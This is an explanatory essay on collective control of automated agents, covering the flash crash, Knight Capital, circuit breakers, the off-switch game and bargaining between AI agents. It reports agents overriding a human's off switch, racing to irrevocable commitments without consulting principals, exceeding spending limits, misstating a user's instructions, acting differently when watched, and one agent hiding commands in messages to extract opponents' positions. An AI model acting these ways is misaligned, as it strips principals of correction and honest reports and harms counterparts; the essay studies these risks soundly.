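The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of automated traders together producing a result too quickly for people to stop it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a timeline from the official inquiry by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,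 whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this created a feedback loop, because the sales raised the trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price then dropped by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony for the exchange. Nobody could have reacted in that time, but an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had started. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept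 selling until 2:51, so the recovery began without anyone stopping the program that set off the crash.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these were orders from ordinary investors.

The programs seem to have done what their owners wanted. The fund sold its contracts at the pace it had specified. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 busiest traders among those who buy and sell all day without building up a large position. During the crash, these traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 as the price fell further. The pause probably helped, because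 the recovery began within seconds of it, but we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it.

### Knight Capital

Two years later, people at the trading firm Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a fast process and still lost a great deal of money. The case shows what can go wrong when people try to intervene, but it provides no evidence about what obedient agents do together, because Knight's system was faulty.

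According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight order-handling servers. The eighth still had an old program that kept sending orders after a customer's order had been filled. On 1 August 2012, it sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, which resulted in 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

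Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sound an alarm or stop any orders. Trading continued while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program there too.

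The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through an incident like this, and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight did have an automatic shutdown that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but the system that sent the orders had nothing similar.

### Too fast to interrupt

Many smaller price swings are over before anyone notices them. Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us* reports on research by the physicist Neil Johnson, who counted every case in which a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. Between January 2006 and February 2011, 18,520 of these swings, or about 14 per trading day, took less than a second and a half.

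*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares such swings in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021. It agrees that people have very little chance to intervene, and notes that researchers still dispute their causes. Markets have carried on despite thousands of these events, so a process that is too fast to interrupt isn't always disastrous. It becomes dangerous if it can keep growing or do damage that nobody can reverse.

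### Brakes that people set in advance

The E-mini's five-second pause is a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Circuit breakers can give people collective control over events that nobody could steer as they happen. If people jointly decide beforehand to stop trading rather than let a certain kind of fall continue, and trading then stops, the outcome follows their joint intention. Who has this control depends on who sets the rule and who can change it.

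The E-mini was a fairly easy case. All trading took place on one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. The exchange also had a simple quantity to watch, and its rule halted trading if a chain of automatic orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than 6 points. A five-second pause did little harm.

The same shares trade on several exchanges, so all the exchanges need to follow the same rule for pausing trading. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges worked on limits to how far the price of a single share could move before trading in it paused. Since 2011, US brokers have also had to put automatic limits on their own orders. Knight was subject to that rule and had concluded that it complied, so requiring limits doesn't guarantee that brokers have them.

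A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading index moved by 7%. The breaker closed them on two of its first four days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before it was triggered. Regulators then suspended it.

Similar brakes could work for AI agents that depend on a shared service. When Anthropic's agents made 2.4 million requests for places in a queue, a limit on requests per agent would have prevented most of them, whatever the agents were trying to do. A developer could also pause every copy of its model at once if warning signs appeared. But this would leave other developers' agents running, much as the E-mini pause left shares unprotected. Many harms also lack an obvious number to watch. And some agents, such as those that balance a power grid, can't safely stop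 mid-task.

### Why an agent might accept an off switch

Mechanisms for stopping agents work only if the agents let people use them. In 2017, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game* to study when an agent would let a human switch it off. In the game, the agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the agent off.

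Suppose Anna's agent is deciding whether to drill a well. It estimates a 60% chance that the well would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would leave her 10 worse off. Drilling immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for Anna to decide and she always makes the right choice, she gets 10 when the well is good and 0 when it isn't, an average of 6. The agent therefore waits, even though it considers only the result and has no rule against overriding her.

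This depends on the agent's opinion of Anna's judgement. If it thought she would make the right choice less than 60% of the time, it would do better to drill without asking. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out the exact condition for an agent whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how erratic the human's choices are, the agent waits when

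> |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent is therefore more willing to wait if it is unsure what the action is worth and expects the human to choose well.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents that would each wait on their own may both override the human when they act together. In their example, each agent runs one advertising campaign, and both answer to the same marketing manager, who has an off switch. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so their joint value is

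> 0.4 × (value of campaign 1) + 0.6 × (value of campaign 2).

Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other campaign −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses erratically (β = 1) and would approve a campaign worth 1 only about 73% of the time. If the other campaign were certain not to run, each agent would wait, because 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5.

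The table shows what each agent expects the firm to gain, with agent 1's estimate first. It leaves out the option of scrapping a campaign, which neither agent would choose here.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0.39 / 0.40 | −0.18 / 0.39 |
| **Agent 1 launches** | 0.41 / 0.03 | −0.10 / 0.10 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, since 0.41 is more than 0.39. Agent 2 then prefers to launch as well, because 0.10 is more than 0.03. Both therefore override the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited. They have the same goal and disagree only about which campaign is good. Each launches because, if it waits, the manager might run only the campaign the other agent favors.

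The reason is that if agent 2 launches, agent 1 decides only whether to move 40% of the budget from campaign 2 to its own campaign, not whether to spend money on advertising. Agent 1 is more confident that its own campaign is better than campaign 2 than that its own is worth running at all. It believes the move is worth 0.384 on average, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16.

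Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the joint value is simply the sum of the two separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it can't change which one is best. A group of any size then accepts the off switch exactly when each of its members would alone. But a small departure from this sum can bring the problem back. Suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, and an agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.4. If it expects the other agent to launch, launching too is worth 0.55 to it, above the limit of 0.5.

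In this example, each agent would only barely have waited on its own, but Agrawal and colleagues found the same failure with many other ways of combining the values. The failure depends on the human being unreliable. If the manager always chose the best option, an agent would never do worse by waiting.

A more important limitation is that these agents accept the off switch only when they expect to benefit from it. Agents that always obeyed a stop command would stop whatever they believed about each other. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's uncertainty to keep it correctable, but it doesn't show that unconditional obedience fails in groups. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied a similar model and found that an agent sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the human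 became less rational, so it can be hard to predict when agents in a group will defer.

### When each agent has a different principal

All the agents in these models answer to one human. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues also describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2.

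Both systems waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both systems acting, as with the bank and its depositors. With these numbers, a system should wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting. The countries could lose control because each fears the other's system, even though both governments want to be consulted. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as a case of their theorem.

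Several approaches might help groups of agents accept correction. Developers could divide work so that its total value is close to the sum of each agent's contribution, make each agent take account of its effects on the others, or reward agents for waiting together. Letting agents communicate might also help, unless they use it to mislead each other. These are ideas for future research, and nobody yet knows how well they would work outside a simple model.

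### Whether obedient agents would warn their principals

Greenblatt and Shulman both expect people with honest AI advisers to learn where things are heading in time to act. An obedient agent would probably tell its principal what it knew if asked. But a warning helps only if someone is watching the whole process and someone who hears the warning has the authority to stop the process.

Anna's agent has data on how much water she pumps, but it may not have data on a thousand other farms. Each agent could truthfully report that its own farm makes almost no difference. Someone has to add up the figures to see the danger, and the farmers may have told their agents to keep those figures confidential. Even regulators can find this difficult. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that they needed nearly two weeks to publish preliminary findings on the flash crash, for which they had collected data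 on more than 19 billion shares. AI could analyse such data much faster, but only if somebody gives it access.

Someone also has to recognise the warning. Knight's 97 e-mails were accurate and came up to an hour and a half early, but they made no difference. An AI agent could explain the danger better and try again when nobody replied, but it could also send too many alerts. Someone alerted to every swing of the kind Johnson counted would get 14 messages on a typical day, and might well ignore the one that mattered.

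Authority is harder to arrange, because most principals can stop only their own agents. Anna can switch off her pump, but a warning doesn't remove her reason to keep it running. Many people acting responsibly isn't enough either. If a process doubles every hour and half of the people behind it shut down their agents, the remaining agents can bring it back to its old size an hour later. When the E-mini crashed, the exchange could both see all the trading and stop it, but few other collective processes have anyone who can do both.

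People have the most time to act on warnings about slow changes, such as the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If the problem doubles every five years, a response could take up to seven years and still work. But people may become less able to respond during those years. A government that gets more of its income from AI companies each year will find it harder to restrict them, and could decide that it can't afford to act even on an accurate and timely warning.

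## Whether agents negotiating for their principals can restore collective control

Anna can't switch off Ben's pumps, but her agent could agree with his that both will pump lightly, so that each farm earns 3 instead of 1. People have always been able to make such deals, but often they don't, because it takes time and money to find everyone involved, settle the terms and check that they keep their word. AI agents could do this work very cheaply. Some people therefore expect negotiation between agents to solve many of the problems that arise when each agent looks after its own principal.

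### Bargaining over noise and diesel fumes

The idea goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose running a grain dryer at night is worth €50 to Anna, but the noise costs Ben €80. If Ben has a right to quiet, Anna can't offer him enough to accept the noise, so the dryer stays off. If Anna has a right to make noise, Ben can pay her €65 to switch it off, and both are better off. The dryer stays off either way, and the right only determines whether Ben pays Anna. According to the *Coase theorem*, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain until no Pareto improvement is left.

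Coase knew that bargaining usually costs something. If Ben needed a €40 lawyer to draw up the agreement, the fee would exceed the €30 he and Anna could gain between them, and the dryer would keep running. Economists call such expenses *transaction costs*. An agent that did the lawyer's work for a few cents would make the deal worthwhile again.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) imagines cities where agents negotiate like this for everyone. If you have a child with asthma, your agent charges diesel trucks more to enter your street, and a truck's agent works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road for her. A ban on traffic couldn't make such distinctions, because the officials who wrote it couldn't know how much each trip mattered. Agents could also help people act together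 when organising is now too much trouble. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand a joint price. For some community decisions, Krier would have agents cast equal votes instead, so that rich people couldn't outbid everyone else.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons for optimism. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because this doesn't take up a person's time. It can ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing that a particular applicant wants to know, if both sides have told their agents to ask every permitted question. But when something takes less effort, people may do too much of it. Employers already struggle with large numbers of AI-written job applications. Sellers may also respond to better shopping agents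 by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on welfare is still open.

A good bargain can restore collective control as well as welfare. If Anna and Ben agree on light pumping and their agents keep to it, the outcome is one they jointly intended. But no bargain can give people more than the situation allows. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the highest average payoff available from the ideal one, in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at the same time. For the two cars choosing between the autobahn and the beachfront, these are 4 and 6. Negotiation could achieve 4 but not 6, because the cars can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

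### Secrets that get in the way of deals

Negotiators often know things that the other side doesn't. Suppose Anna has a used pump to sell. She wants at least €400 for it, and Ben would pay up to €600, but each knows only their own limit and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000. They submit sealed prices, and if Ben's is at least as high as Anna's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, Ben offers €483 and Anna asks for €517, so they miss a deal that would have gained them €200 in total.

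The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can avoid all such losses if both sides take part voluntarily, nobody else contributes money, and neither side knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. Removing the incentive to lie can require outside money. Suppose Ben paid the minimum that Anna states, and Anna received the maximum that Ben states. Neither could gain by lying, because their own statement wouldn't affect their own price. But Anna would receive more than Ben paid, and someone else would have to make up the difference.

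With limits between 0 and 1, the possible gain from trade averages 1/6 per negotiation. The best procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. If d is the difference between them, the average gain is

> ∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64.

That is about 84% of 1/6. For pumps like Anna's, the average gain falls from €167 to €141 per negotiation. The procedure misses the 44% of worthwhile deals with the smallest gains.

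Agents can't overcome this limit through skill alone, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. They could avoid it only by changing the conditions, for example by giving each other proof of what their principals would accept. In ordinary markets, the loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join.

The problem grows when people have to pay for something together. Suppose a group of farmers wants a basin to refill a shared aquifer, at a cost of €25 per member. Each member's benefit could be anything from €0 to €100, and only that member knows it. The average benefit is twice the cost, but in a large group, one person's answer hardly ever decides whether the basin gets built, so everyone has a reason to understate their benefit and let the others pay. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that in cases like this, the chance that the project goes ahead approaches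 zero as the group grows, under any voluntary procedure that covers its own costs. The table applies their reasoning to the basin.

| Members | Chance that the basin is worth building | Highest chance of building it voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Less than 0.01% |

Groups usually get around this by making everyone pay, as governments do with taxes. Easy negotiation wouldn't remove the need for compulsory payment, because each farmer would still have a reason to hide what the basin is worth to her.

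Krier recognises a similar problem when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. He suggests that each homeowner privately state the lowest payment they would accept, so that software can make the developer a single offer. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, since they would all receive the same price. But if every owner has to agree, the price must satisfy whoever states the highest minimum, and that person can raise it by asking for more. Krier adds safeguards, such as taxing people on the value they claim and making those who block a project compensate everyone who loses by it. These might work well, but they would weaken the owners' veto, so somebody would have to impose them.

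Bargaining also can't settle who starts with which rights. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and points out that a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier wants courts and elected governments to define the basic rights, enforce the agreements, and forbid some things, such as releasing a pathogen, no matter how much anyone would pay. People would therefore need some collective control before their agents began to bargain.

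### Promises that other agents can check

A deal also has to hold when each party would gain by breaking it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Every layoff reduces what customers can spend, and other firms bear most of that loss. The firms would do better if they all automated less, but each would still gain by automating more, even if negotiation were free. They need a way to make promises binding, and AI agents may be able to provide one that people can't.

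The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in 2004 with an idea called *program equilibrium*. Suppose Anna and Ben each hand in a program that can read the other's code before it decides how to pump. Both programs contain this rule:

> If the other program is identical to this one, pump lightly. Otherwise, pump heavily.

The programs match, so both farms earn 3. If Ben submits a program that always pumps heavily, Anna's program detects the difference and pumps heavily too, and Ben earns 1. Neither farmer can gain by changing programs, even though light pumping isn't an equilibrium when the farmers choose their pumping directly.

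This version is fragile, because a single extra comma would lead to heavy pumping. Later researchers designed more tolerant programs, which cooperate if they can predict that the other program will. A greater difficulty is that today's agents run on neural networks, and reading a network's billions of numbers doesn't reveal what the agent will do. Anna would also need proof that the program she inspected is the one running Ben's pumps.

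Farmers who can make binding promises still have to decide which promises to make. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that if two parties have enough ways to make their commitments depend on each other's, any feasible result can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each party at least what they could guarantee themselves. Each farm can guarantee itself 1, so an average of 3 for both can be an equilibrium. So can an arrangement in which both pump lightly in half of the seasons and only Anna pumps heavily in the rest, which gives her an average of 4 and Ben 1.5.

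Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in 2021 that principals could at least make failed negotiations less harmful. Suppose each farmer's agent either insists on a disputed share of the water or gives way. If both insist, the farmers go to court and lose 5 each. The farmers could tell their agents to negotiate exactly as before but to settle any clash by arbitration, where each farmer loses only 1. If one negotiation in ten ends in a clash, each farmer saves 0.4 per negotiation on average. Neither farmer can be worse off, however often the agents clash, so the new instruction is a *safe Pareto improvement*.

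Letting agents settle clashes by negotiation is safe only if they keep behaving as though a clash meant going to court. If they took into account that negotiation costs less, they might clash more often. People would find it hard to ignore the lower cost and even harder to prove that they were ignoring it, but a developer might be able to build an agent that ignores it and can prove that it does.

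### Letting the AIs work it out

If people can't design cooperative agents, perhaps obedient agents could do it for them. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made this argument in response to Critch's production web, a scenario in which competing companies end up outside human control. Once we can align an AI with one user, she argued, we can ask it to design more cooperative AIs, even if it isn't cooperative itself. Uncooperative AIs would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought solving alignment for single users would plausibly be enough, but wanted more research on the question.

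In the farm example, Anna's agent could turn itself into a *conditional cooperator*, which pumps lightly only when it recognises another of its kind. If it never makes a mistake, Anna can't lose by the change, and she gains 2 if Ben's agent has changed too, so even a small chance of that is enough to make the change worthwhile. Suppose instead that conditional cooperators always recognise each other but mistake a selfish agent for one of their own one time in ten. The change is then worthwhile only if the chance that Ben's agent has changed is more than about 6%. Kosoy's argument is therefore strong if agents can recognise each other reliably, and much weaker if they can easily mistake a selfish agent for a cooperative one.

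Critch still thought extra researchers would do more good by working on how AIs bargain with each other, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what they want. Kosoy's argument also depends on there being time to design cooperative agents before uncooperative ones do serious damage.

### Racing to commit

Binding promises can also make agreement harder. Anna's agent could irrevocably commit to accepting only the arrangement worth 4 to her and 1.5 to Ben, and to pumping heavily otherwise. Ben's agent would then do best to accept, since Ben would get 1.5 instead of 1. But Ben's agent could make the same kind of commitment in Ben's favor. If both agents commit before hearing from each other, both have to pump heavily, even though both wanted a deal.

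The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described such *commitment races* in 2019. Each side has a reason to commit quickly, before it has thought the matter through or found out what the other side wants, and without waiting for its principal. An agent could protect itself by refusing to give in to such threats, but that refusal is a commitment too. Two agents that both reject unfair deals can end up with nothing if they disagree about what is fair.

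Principals could reduce the danger by agreeing on how to split the gains before their agents start negotiating. They could also require human approval for irrevocable commitments, though an agent under that rule might lose out to one that can commit at once.

### Greenblatt and Duvenaud

One of the main disagreements about gradual disempowerment is whether good AI representatives would be enough to prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt agrees with John Wentworth that the problem would largely go away if everyone had an aligned, corrigible AI that represented their interests and controlled their assets. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He isn't certain, and for him the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

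His main example is a set of local powers in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might commit to threats or other exotic strategies that rule out a settlement. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they fear it will eventually leave their side with no power.

Duvenaud also imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have people who faithfully represent them, but other people and organisations work only for themselves. The representatives can't always create wealth as freely as these independent actors, so they slowly lose influence. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then the rent bankrupts them.

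The monkey analogy is a good warning, but it doesn't fit the premise that every AI obeys someone, because many of the people in the city don't work for any monkey. If they all did, the monkeys would together own the whole city, although a few might own nearly all of it. The arms race is a better test of Greenblatt's view because every diplomat in it can be perfectly loyal.

The theory so far doesn't settle whether negotiating agents can restore collective control. Smarter agents can find better deals and check more promises, but they can also make more convincing threats and hide information better. Greenblatt's view seems most plausible where agents can verify each other's promises and their principals have already agreed on how to divide the gains. Duvenaud's seems more plausible among rival states, which have secrets to protect and no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

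### What happened when agents bargained

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents negotiate, mostly over ordinary purchases. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more for themselves from the deals they made but reduced the two sides' combined gain.

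One agent claimed the most value by hiding commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their negotiating positions, then pushing for better terms. Its opponents' satisfaction was among the lowest 4% in the competition. Secrets that block a deal between honest negotiators may therefore be easy to steal, but the theft that makes bargaining more efficient also leaves the victim worse off.

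The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and protected its own plans from such attacks. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top both for creating value and for claiming it. This gives some support to the hopeful case, because the instructions that did best for their own side also left opponents highly satisfied.

In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), nine kinds of negotiating program competed in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargained in pairs, and a matching procedure then determined which deals went ahead. No program won in every role and market condition. One program trained only on isolated negotiations found a match 62% of the time when the market was balanced, but only 16% of the time when customers were scarce. Nine language models also competed. They did significantly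 worse than the two strongest specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons, and never significantly better. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Agents can also choose worse deals when they have more options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent for each. Some customers' agents came close to the best possible result when they received a short list of the three best matches. But when the agents did their own searches, customer welfare fell as the list of results grew from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave businesses that replied quickly an advantage over those with better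 offers. Newer models may search much better, but Krier's proposal needs agents that can deal well with thousands of counterparts.

In the experiments that come closest to restoring collective control, agents write contracts with each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents could negotiate and carry out their own contracts, ranging from formal code to plain English. The agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions, as people often are when they most need an agreement.

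### What people with weaker agents lose

Krier expects good agents to become cheap enough for everyone, and as an analogy notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. He would also give poor people vouchers for agents. Shahidi and colleagues agree that copying software costs almost nothing, but point out that whoever pays for more computing power might do better in a negotiation, in which case prices could rise with the stakes.

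Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much money users lose when a weaker agent negotiates for them. Agents negotiated prices for electronics, vehicles and property, with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 on one side or both. Weaker agents paid up to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 when buying and received about 9.5% less on average when selling. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, also exceeded its user's spending limit in about 12% of cases. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, so a large budget could be a disadvantage.

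In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded with one another without asking for approval, and one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In the market where people actually exchanged the goods, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

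Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time without carrying out the trades. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku users made about two fewer deals on average and got worse prices. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku.

| | Weaker agent buys | Weaker agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhu and colleagues** | Pays 1–2% more | Receives 7–14% less |
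| **Anthropic** | Pays $2.45 more | Receives $2.68 less |

The average price in Anthropic's markets was about $20, so the weaker agents cost their users around 12 or 13% of that per item. People didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

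These were small sums among colleagues, who may have cared more about the fun than the price. But in larger transactions, people could keep losing money to those with better agents and have no reason to complain or switch agents.

### Agreements that principals can't follow

Suppose the farmers' agents agree on a 300-page contract about the aquifer, and neither Anna nor Ben can understand it. They may still control the outcome if they decided the important things themselves. If they had first agreed to keep the water above a certain level and split the gains equally, the contract would only fill in the details of a plan they share, and they could check the water level without reading it. But if the agents also chose the level and the split, the farmers would have authorised the contract without having a joint intention for it to implement. They might be happy with the result and still not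 know how to get a different one.

It could help to have the farmers ratify the terms before they take effect. For their approval to mean much, they would need to know what each side gives up, what happens if someone breaks the agreement, and how to leave it. They would also need a realistic alternative. If the only choice is between this contract and a ruined aquifer, whoever wrote the contract has most of the control. The agents could instead present several agreements that both sides would accept and let the farmers choose.

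Anna shouldn't rely only on her satisfaction or on the agent that negotiated for her to judge the deal. Participants in Anthropic's study were about as satisfied with weaker agents as with stronger ones. A second agent, preferably running on a different model, could look for a better deal that the first one missed, though different models often make the same mistakes.

People can't approve every deal their agents make. If Anna's agent made 1,000 small deals a day and she spent a minute on each, she would need almost 17 hours. She could instead approve general rules and review only unusual or expensive deals. She would also need limits on the combined effect of the deals, because a thousand harmless ones can add up to something she would have refused.

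*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents made more aggressive opening offers on average when their user took part, though not in every game. One user described a figure as a target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable." Misstatements like this could lead two users to reject a deal that both would have liked, because neither heard what the other would accept.

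Having to ask for approval can strengthen a negotiator, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. If Ben's agent truthfully says that Ben will reject anything less than an equal split, Anna's agent can't get more than half by pressing it for a quick concession. A rule that no commitment counts until both principals approve it would also slow a commitment race. But the rule has to bind both sides, or the agent that doesn't need approval can still commit first.

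Large groups also struggle to reach unanimous agreement. If 100 people must all approve an agreement and each is 99% likely to do so, it has only a 37% chance of passing. Anyone whose approval is essential can also hold out for a better deal, as Krier's homeowners can. Letting a majority approve the agreement would avoid these problems, but it would bind people who voted against it and do nothing for anyone who had no place in the negotiation. The group would therefore have to agree on how to ratify deals before its agents made any, and the agents can't make that decision for it without raising the same problem of ratification.
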